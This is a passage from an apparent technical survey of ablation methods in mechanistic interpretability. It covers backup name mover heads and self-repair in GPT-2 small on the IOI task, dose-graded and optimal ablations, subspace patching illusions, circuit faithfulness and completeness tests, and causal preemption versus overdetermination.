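Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each of the eight documented backups interacts with the three name movers as a group, using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as in their single-head experiments. Adding the interaction to a backup's ordinary noising effect gives its effect once the name movers are ablated.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated | Interaction |
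|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

Head 10.2 fits the usual meaning of "backup", since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Heads 10.6 and 11.9 also fit, but to a lesser degree. Head 11.2 works against the right name in the intact model and supports it after the removal, so only part of its change is new support. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 barely interact with the name movers, although they are three of the four heads that most resemble them. In this experiment, they act more like additional weak name movers than like backups.

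The label "backup name mover" has been used for heads that resemble a name mover, heads that have a direct effect after the knockout, and heads that gain importance because of the knockout. These are separate properties, and only the last is evidence of backup. A researcher who tests a new method against the eight documented heads is partly testing whether the method reproduces the 2% cutoff.

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 may still respond to the loss of the name movers despite their small interactions, because the interactions are calculated from total effects, which include the reactions of later components. Suppose a head's direct contribution grows by 0.2 when the name movers are ablated, but other heads now restore an extra 0.2 when that head is ablated too. Its interaction with the name movers is then zero, even though it partly compensates for their loss. Measuring the head's direct contribution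 before and after ablating the name movers would reveal the change.

A positive interaction can also have causes other than backup. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.6 shrinks the noising effect of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. This is probably because S-inhibition heads also steer the negative name movers toward "Mary", so removing them weakens the suppression of that name. The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head all have negative interactions, as expected for heads that act in a chain.

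### Why the experiments disagree about individual heads

To remove the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences about unrelated people, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from individual sentences of that kind, and Gong and colleagues used zeros. A name mover's output on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie may still indicate that the head has copied a name. Averaging over such sentences would preserve this information, whereas zeros delete it. If backup heads respond to whether any name has been copied, zero ablation should make them compensate more than the other two replacements do.

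Gong and colleagues found that their ranking of heads remained stable whether they replaced head outputs with zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise, with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97. But the averages and resampled values came from ordinary IOI sentences, and a stable ranking doesn't mean that each head's effect stays the same.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects on the logit difference, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects on it, and Gong and colleagues measured any change in the output distribution. A head such as 10.10 could therefore have a large direct effect after the knockout and a high growth score, yet almost no interaction in the table above. To decide whether it is a backup, researchers would need to measure its direct and total effects on the same sentences, before and after removing the name movers,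 with each of the three replacements.

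## Experiments that vary the size and value of the replacement

Replacing a component's output with zeros, an average or a resampled output changes it by different amounts, so later components have more or less to react to. An ordinary ablation experiment tries one replacement, so it measures a later component's contribution only in the intact run and the ablated run. Those two measurements don't determine how the contribution varies with the size of the change.

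Suppose a later neuron adds nothing to the answer in the intact model and 1 logit after an ablation. It may respond in proportion to the lost signal, adding 0.5 logits when half of the signal is gone, or it may stay inactive until most of the signal is gone. Only a replacement that removes part of the signal can distinguish these two cases.

### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues put all replacements on a common scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the attribute they assert. Take a neuron that carries the model's verdict, with activation a on the statement the model is reading and a' on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations and Δ = a' − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

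λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. At a dose of 0, the neuron's value is halfway between the two and no longer indicates whether the statement is true.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation has a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which moves the neuron past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +2, so the dose is +2 and the ablation exaggerates the normal signal. Setting this neuron to zero therefore pushes both statements toward "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal.

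Mean ablation does better on this pair if the average activation is 2, because the dose is then 0. But for a pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same average gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement is sampled. This may be one reason McGrath and colleagues got such different results from individual replacement prompts.

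### A nearly straight response

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiment on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models answered "True" or "False", and the outcome was the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over several spellings. Each model judged both statements correctly in 478 to 598 pairs. The core, as they call it, is one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Replacing the core's values with those from the other statement in the pair lowered the outcome by 53 to 57%.

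The experiment then measures later directions, each of which is a fixed vector that a component writes, scaled by a single number. Most are MLP neurons. Ahmad and colleagues chose them from the weights alone, because they promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose:

1. Run the statement with the core at that dose and record the outcome.
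2. Run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose, which puts it equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Save the later direction's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the saved activation inserted. The drop in the outcome is the direction's contribution.

This is noising inside a model that the experimenter has already altered. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

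E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, which comes from information that reaches the direction without passing through the core. The slope γ measures how the core's signal changes the contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope, which opposes the core, a counterweight, and one with a positive slope, which reinforces it, a relay.

Of the 81 directions that the core can affect, 52 had slopes reliably below zero and 16 had slopes reliably above zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the researchers picked the directions, so it is weak evidence about the models as a whole.

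They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The predictions had a median error of 9% of each direction's range and explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's weighted squared error. The results therefore support a smooth response, but not specifically a linear one. Most responses leveled off at doses beyond −1.

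The measurement also hides some kinds of threshold. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which the core exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. If the core is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, this neuron is inactive over half of the range. But its measured contribution is the difference between its outputs in two runs whose cores lie equally far above and below 2. On the true statement, that difference is 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 at the five doses, so it changes linearly with dose despite the threshold.

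The weights partly predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the vector the core writes and the weights with which each later direction reads the stream, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. This relative similarity had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope, depending on the model. It doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it tracks a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope.

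### The same test on IOI

For the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps toward the outputs these heads produce when the names in the sentence are exchanged. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of them responded nearly linearly with reliable slopes, all negative. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.886. Backup heads 11.2 and 10.2 followed with −0.127 and −0.084. These two backups also interacted most with the name movers in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment.

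Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a response that changed direction partway, apparently because it was also responding to head 10.7. When the researchers varied 10.7 together with the name movers, a linear fit explained 97% of the variance in 11.10's response, up from 41%.

The reported IOI results compare each head with its output in an unaltered run of the partner sentence, so thresholds don't cancel out as they can in the true/false experiment. The IOI results are therefore better evidence for a gradual response, though they cover only ten heads in one small model.

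### Standing opposition or a recruited backup

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation causes compensation by releasing opposition that was already present. Backup heads are usually described as dormant until another head is removed. If ablation releases existing opposition, a later component should start to change with the first small reduction in the core's signal and keep changing in proportion to the reduction, whereas a dormant backup with a threshold should not respond to small reductions. The results for intermediate reductions favor a gradual change.

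A gradual response doesn't rule out backup, however. Two neurons in Mistral both count as counterweights, and their fitted lines give these contributions in logits:

| Neuron | Intact (dose 1) | Signal removed (dose 0) | Signal reversed (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8773 in layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| 4907 in layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Neuron 8773 opposes the right verdict in the intact model and opposes it less once the core's signal is gone, so its change reflects the end of erasure. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the verdict afterward, which is what researchers normally mean by a backup. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it was never dormant, because other inputs gave it a contribution of 0.095 and the core's opposition of 0.093 cancelled almost all of it. Neuron 4907 is still a backup on this account, which explains how a backup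 could work without a switch to turn it on.

A low ablation score is close to the core's net contribution if the compensation comes from neurons like 8773, as with any erasure, but it understates the core's contribution if the compensation comes from neurons like 4907. The slope can be negative in both cases, so the researcher also needs the intercept to tell them apart.

Varying the dose leaves one form of recruitment untested, because moving a head between its outputs on two prompts preserves whatever those outputs have in common. A name mover whose output is halfway between "Mary" and "John" may still signal that a name has been copied. If backup heads respond to the absence of that signal, no dose between 1 and −1 will trigger them, but zero ablation might. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that respond only to an ablation.

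The broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence. The main experiment covers one task, one prompt template and one answer position, and its directions are all recognizably connected to truth or falsity. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the responding directions restored only 6 to 11% of what the intervention on the core had destroyed. The experiments do establish that many later components already react to the core in ordinary runs, so a change after ablation is not in itself evidence that a component has switched on.

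### Choosing the replacement by optimization

If the replacement matters this much, one option is to choose the constant that does the least harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the optimal constant a* as the one that minimizes the model's average loss when the component always outputs it:

a* = argmin over a of E[loss with the component fixed at a]

The mean is the constant that minimizes the average squared distance to the component's actual outputs, so it is a reasonable replacement when later computation is roughly linear, but it can be a poor one otherwise. Suppose a component writes 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, and later layers handle 0 badly because they never receive it. Replacing the output with a constant adds nothing to the loss if the constant equals the original output, 1 if it has the wrong sign, and 3 if it is 0. Mean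 ablation then raises the average loss by 3, while a constant of 1 raises it by only 0.5, so most of the increase from mean ablation is due to 0 being an unusual input for the later layers.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the constant at the component's mean over the task's prompts and optimizes it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves.

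A large increase in loss under optimal ablation is strong evidence of importance, since no other constant would do better on those prompts. A small increase is still ambiguous, because the constant that gives the lowest loss may be the one that makes the backups respond most strongly. Optimal ablation thus reduces the damage from unsuitable replacements but doesn't reduce compensation, and may increase it.

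### Perturbations of the same size

Researchers can also account for damage from the replacement itself by measuring how much damage any change of that size would cause. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* for an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Mean ablation adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the block's mean output minus its actual output. Their control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled. If ablation adds (3, 0, −1), the control might add (−1, 3, 0), which has the same length and is added at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed.

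On 50,000 images, single-block ablations in the smallest version of MambaVision lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled vectors lowered it by nearly the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to 0.016 points. In two classifiers built only from attention blocks, real ablations lowered accuracy more than shuffled ones did, by up to 4.2 points for a single block in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. The control can therefore detect the loss of a block's content when that loss affects accuracy.

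Ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage that any difference between replacements must be small. When Kousar and Zia measured accuracy, the share of the damage due to content was about the same as in Swin-T, though far below that in DeiT-Small. The block never outputs a shuffled vector, so shuffling may do harm of its own, and two replacements that do equal damage may do so for different reasons.

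The group results bear more directly on compensation. Removing all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. Shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less, so most of the excess came from losing what the blocks jointly carried. For pairs of adjacent blocks, however, the controls reproduced most of the excess as long as they kept the two changes aligned with each other. A positive interaction between two neighboring components may therefore come from the size of the combined change rather than from backup. Gong and colleagues' random head sets in GPT-2 small, which are matched to the name movers by damage, serve a similar purpose.

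### Activations that no prompt produces

Even a replacement taken from a real prompt can put the model in an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. One prompt produces (1, 0) and a second produces (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disc. With enough patches, some activations will fall outside the natural region for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

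Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of prompts, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned subspaces. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other.

Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that ordinary prompts don't use, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim, since one that doesn't affect the final answer can still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate layer. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem for learned subspaces by penalizing unnatural activations during the search. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this penalty didn't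 lower the accuracy of the patches.

Patching a whole head creates the same kind of mismatch between the head and its bypass, so some of the compensation that follows may never occur in normal use. Keeping the dose between 1 and −1 limits how far the head's own output strays, but doesn't prevent the mismatch.

### Subspace patches and dormant pathways

Compensation usually makes a component look less important than it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching only part of a component can instead exaggerate its importance. A subspace patch changes an activation only along chosen directions. Researchers often use gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the answer they want.

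The paper's example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always 0, so it is dormant. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the run on 5, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed.

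Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They paired IOI sentences that differ only in which name comes first, and searched for a single direction that carries this order to the name movers. They looked in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which plays almost no part in the known circuit, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. If it is above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

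| Patched part | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The best single direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, patching one direction has a large effect, although replacing the whole activation has none. Most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation. Makelov and colleagues found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the search can find an effective direction where the model has learned nothing relevant.

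They also describe the effect as the result of patching only one of two parts of the MLP that respond to the order of the names and cancel each other. This resembles erasure, except that the cancellation happens inside one component.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard it as a fact about how networks represent information, and argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects correct directions. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to the third unit and find that the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length, and a patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output back to 5. The corrected test also gives 5 for the misleading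 direction, so a network with a single output can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits combine several components, and that three components with effects this large would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize separate experiments on factual recall for searching and testing on the same single pair of facts. That criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

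The 46.7% effect doesn't measure what the MLP contributes to the task, because replacing the MLP's whole activation doesn't lower the logit difference. Researchers who report a subspace effect should report the whole-component effect next to it. If only the subspace patch has an effect, they need further evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts.

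## Scores for whole circuits

Researchers usually measure single components to find a circuit, the part of the model's computation graph that carries out a behavior. A circuit can be a set of components or a set of edges. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it, then compare the circuit's answers with the full model's.

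### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues defined two tests that later work still uses. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference on IOI sentences, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is intact. A circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

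A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical branches and combines them with an OR gate. Either branch alone reproduces the output, so a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the researcher removes the same heads K from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

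In the example, if K is the branch that the circuit contains, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the model still answers correctly using the other branch.

The gap should be small for every possible K, but the circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole functional groups, and found only small gaps. They then used a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap. It found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

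A simpler circuit without the backup name movers or the negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, which was better than the full 26-head circuit. The errors from leaving out heads that support the right name and heads that oppose it probably cancelled. The simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when K was a random set or a functional group, because the full model still had its backups and the circuit did not.

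### Faithfulness as the effect of one large ablation

If the ablation is noising, the faithfulness gap (without the absolute value) is the effect of noising everything outside the circuit together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the gap therefore includes every interaction among the outside heads as well as their separate effects. The IOI circuit leaves out 118 heads, so 6,903 pairs could interact, as could larger groups.

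A small gap doesn't show that the outside heads are unimportant, because one of them might add 1 to the logit difference while another subtracts 1. Redundant outside heads can also make the gap large even though each one's separate effect is zero.

A circuit can also outscore the model it comes from. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M that scored 3.48 on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Lowering the cutoff to include more of the model in the circuit moved the score toward 1, but not steadily, so a larger circuit was sometimes less faithful than a smaller one.

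### Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the IOI circuit, the other 118 heads, and all 144 heads together, using the 1,000 prompt pairs from their single-head experiments. The table gives the drop in logit difference for each set.

| | Outside heads intact | Outside heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

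Ablating 26 heads reduces the model's performance more than ablating all 144. This holds for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't explain it. The interaction between the 26 heads and the other 118 is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when computed from unrounded values.

In the top row, where the circuit is present, ablating the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. In the bottom row, where the circuit is absent, ablating them *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the model toward the wrong name. This may be because the clean sentence mentions John twice. The circuit normally steers attention away from the repeated name, and without it, other heads that copy names may favor John.

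The heads outside the circuit recompute when the circuit is ablated, so some of the harm may come from changes in their outputs. Freezing them at their clean outputs while ablating the circuit would show how much. A drop smaller than 4.75 would mean that these changes had added to the damage, which is breakage rather than compensation. The eight documented backup name movers are among the 26 ablated heads, so they can't compensate for this ablation.

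The circuit's share of the attention heads' total effect depends on the order of ablation. Ablating the circuit with the other heads intact has an effect of 4.75, which is 129% of the total of 3.68. Ablating it after the other heads has an effect of 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, or 61% of the total. Both calculations are correct, and the difference between them is the interaction between the circuit and the other heads. A paper that reports only one of these shares should state which one it used.

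Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had earlier found this pattern in work on edges, reported in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit had more impact than knocking out the complete model when they replaced the edges' values with those from a counterfactual prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They suspected artifacts of the dataset and concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit. The negative interaction offers a more specific explanation for IOI.

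### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the informal requirements for a circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be statistically independent of how well the full model did.
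- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from a randomly added path does.

Two circuits compiled into Tracr models passed all three tests, while the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. The other two circuits came from small transformers. The one that continues repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one that completes variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit passes the first two tests when the data fail to reject a hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the tests would miss a real violation.

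Despite the failures, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

The minimality test removes an edge while the rest of the circuit is intact, which is when a backup contributes least, so some of the edges labeled unnecessary in the IOI circuit may belong to backups. Wang and colleagues had allowed for this by testing whether each head matters after *some* other set of heads is removed. Under that test, removing each head in their circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

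### How the details of the test change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit by its edges but scored it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing averages with values from individual prompts lowered the scores, as did ignoring the token positions at which each head was supposed to act. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

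Vaidyanathan and colleagues' gap of 1.44 is about three times the original 0.46. This may be partly because they used values from individual prompts and patched each head at every position, while Wang and colleagues used averages and kept track of positions.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher average from per-sentence percentages on real IOI sentences, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit doesn't match the model on many individual sentences,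 even though it does on average.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is no correct circuit until the researcher has chosen an ablation. Their clearest example is a Tracr model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. The edge is needed under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under patching from another prompt, which preserves it. Earlier work had tested discovery methods that patch from other prompts against the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

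For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name, and mean ablation if it only needs to cover the choice between names. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't establish how later heads will respond to either kind of ablation.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Automated methods score every edge, average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much the result depends on the sample. They measured the exact noising effect of every edge in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

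Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and found a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which means two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.799. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

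Changing the method had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. They disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either one.

A similar result on IOI is weaker evidence. The overlap fell to 0.071, with only one shared edge, but the two circuits had just six and nine edges and disagreed with the model on 82% and 69% of prompts. Neither explained the behavior, so it isn't surprising that they differed.

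Some instability comes from noisy estimates and edges near the cutoff, and more data would reduce it. Redundancy may also cause instability, which more data won't fix. If either of two branches is enough, a search for the smallest faithful circuit can return either one, so the result may vary between runs.

### Recovering redundant branches

Chen and colleagues worked out what different search methods do at AND, OR and ADDER gates. For example, take a greedy search by noising at an OR gate with inputs A and B. If it removes A first, the output doesn't change because B is still there, so the search discards A permanently. When it then tries removing B, the output disappears, so it keeps B. Searching in the opposite order would keep A.

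A method that learns which edges to keep, while penalizing the number of edges, also keeps only one input, and which one depends on the method's random starting values. Gradient scores can miss both inputs, because they measure each one while the other is intact. With denoising, the same problems arise at an AND gate instead.

Chen and colleagues solve this by measuring both effects and adding them, which gives TIE + PIE for a single component. In the toy gates, each input to an AND or OR gate scores 1 and each input to an ADDER gate scores 2, so a cutoff below 1 keeps them all. They use distances between output distributions instead of logit differences, so that a component's helpful effect in one run and harmful effect in the other don't cancel out.

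They applied this to three discovery methods in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They tested completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues did, by removing the circuit and measuring how badly the rest of the model performed. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as expected if that method finds neither input of an OR gate.

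The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues made 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, adding denoising reduced the average disagreement by 21.8 edges for greedy search, 4.7 for the gradient method and 89.6 for the method with learned edges. This is good evidence that some of the variation came from arbitrary choices between redundant branches, although the reductions don't show how much disagreement remained.

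Faithfulness barely improved except with the gradient method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits. But a faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so finding the other input can't raise its faithfulness score.

The simpler completeness test can also mislead, because greater damage doesn't always mean that less of the mechanism remains. Ablating the 26 IOI heads did more damage than ablating all 144 heads. Some of the damage can come from the remaining heads pushing the output toward the wrong answer.

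Adding the two effects also misses some kinds of redundancy. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are 1. Removing one input from the clean run doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring one input to the counterfactual run, so all three inputs score 0. A greedy search would discard the first input and keep the other two. That circuit would be complete by Chen and colleagues' test, because removing it leaves a single input, which isn't enough. But it would fail Wang and colleagues' test, because removing one of the two kept inputs breaks the circuit while the full model still works.

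### Completing the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested completeness for one choice of K, the three name movers. They began with a circuit that lacked the backups, added eight heads, and checked whether the enlarged circuit lost as much as the full model when the name movers were removed. If r(C) is the drop in the logit difference that this removal causes in circuit C, with all heads outside C mean-ablated, then

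incompleteness = |r(full model) − r(C)|

They chose the eight heads in several ways, including by growth score, which measures how much a head's effect increases once the name movers are removed.

| Heads added to the circuit | Incompleteness | Documented backups among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Random heads | 0.50 | 0.25 on average |
| Highest gradient scores in the intact model | 0.31 | 0 |
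| Highest growth | 0.24 | 4 |
| Largest effect after removing the name movers | 0.18 | 1 |
| Documented circuit, for comparison | 0.30 | 8 |

The growth score halves the incompleteness, bringing it below that of the documented circuit. This could mean the documented list omits some compensating heads. But the set with the lowest incompleteness includes only one documented backup, and the gradient method's set nearly matches the documented circuit without including any.

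The test doesn't distinguish these cases because it compares only the sizes of the drops. Suppose removing the name movers lowers the full model's score by 0.3, from 2.5 to 2.2, and an incomplete circuit's score by 0.8, from 2.0 to 1.2. Adding real backups to the circuit might raise its score after the removal from 1.2 to 1.7, which makes the drop 0.3 and the incompleteness 0. Adding heads that suppress the right name only while the name movers are active might instead lower its score before the removal from 2.0 to 1.5. The drop is again 0.3, although the circuit has gained no backup and has become worse at the task.

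Gong and colleagues therefore looked at what the added heads do in the full model. The eight heads with the largest effect after the removal did almost none of the repair, probably because heads that were important all along also rank high by that measure. Freezing these eight after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only another 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the heads chosen by growth. Ablating the eight along with the name movers gave logit differences that were, on average, 1.71 away from those after ablating the documented backups. Random heads gave a closer match.

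Judging the sets by damage would have been even more misleading. GPT-2 small still chose the right name 71% of the time with the name movers and the documented backups removed, and 78% of the time with the heads chosen by growth removed instead. Removing the heads chosen by gradient scores lowered accuracy the most, to 18%, though none of them is a documented backup.

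## Definitions of causal contribution when a backup exists

When later components fully compensate for an ablated head, its ablation effect is zero even though its direct effect may be large. We can't determine which of the two is the head's contribution by measuring more precisely, because the ablation effect includes the later components' response and the direct effect excludes it. Philosophers of causation have worked on the same problem since the 1970s.

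### Overdetermination and preemption

David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation begins with counterfactual dependence. An event E depends on an event C if E would happen with C but not without it. Ablation applies this test to a component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two situations where the test misses causes.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit it at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it, so the shattering depends on neither throw. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents the other from acting. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where it was. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

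Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because the primary component normally keeps the backup inactive. The OR gate, whose inputs are both active throughout, is a case of overdetermination. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that the effects of parallel components would usually add up, so that each component has a measurable effect.

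Later results partly support this. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are listed as backups, but their total effect is about the same with or without the name movers, so they look more additive than preempted. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues studied are closer to overdetermination, because two active positions supply nearly the same thing.

### One example under four definitions

Suppose a primary component P is active, and a backup B is inactive but switches on if P is removed. The model's output is 1 if either component is active and 0 otherwise. Removing a component means fixing its own output at 0.

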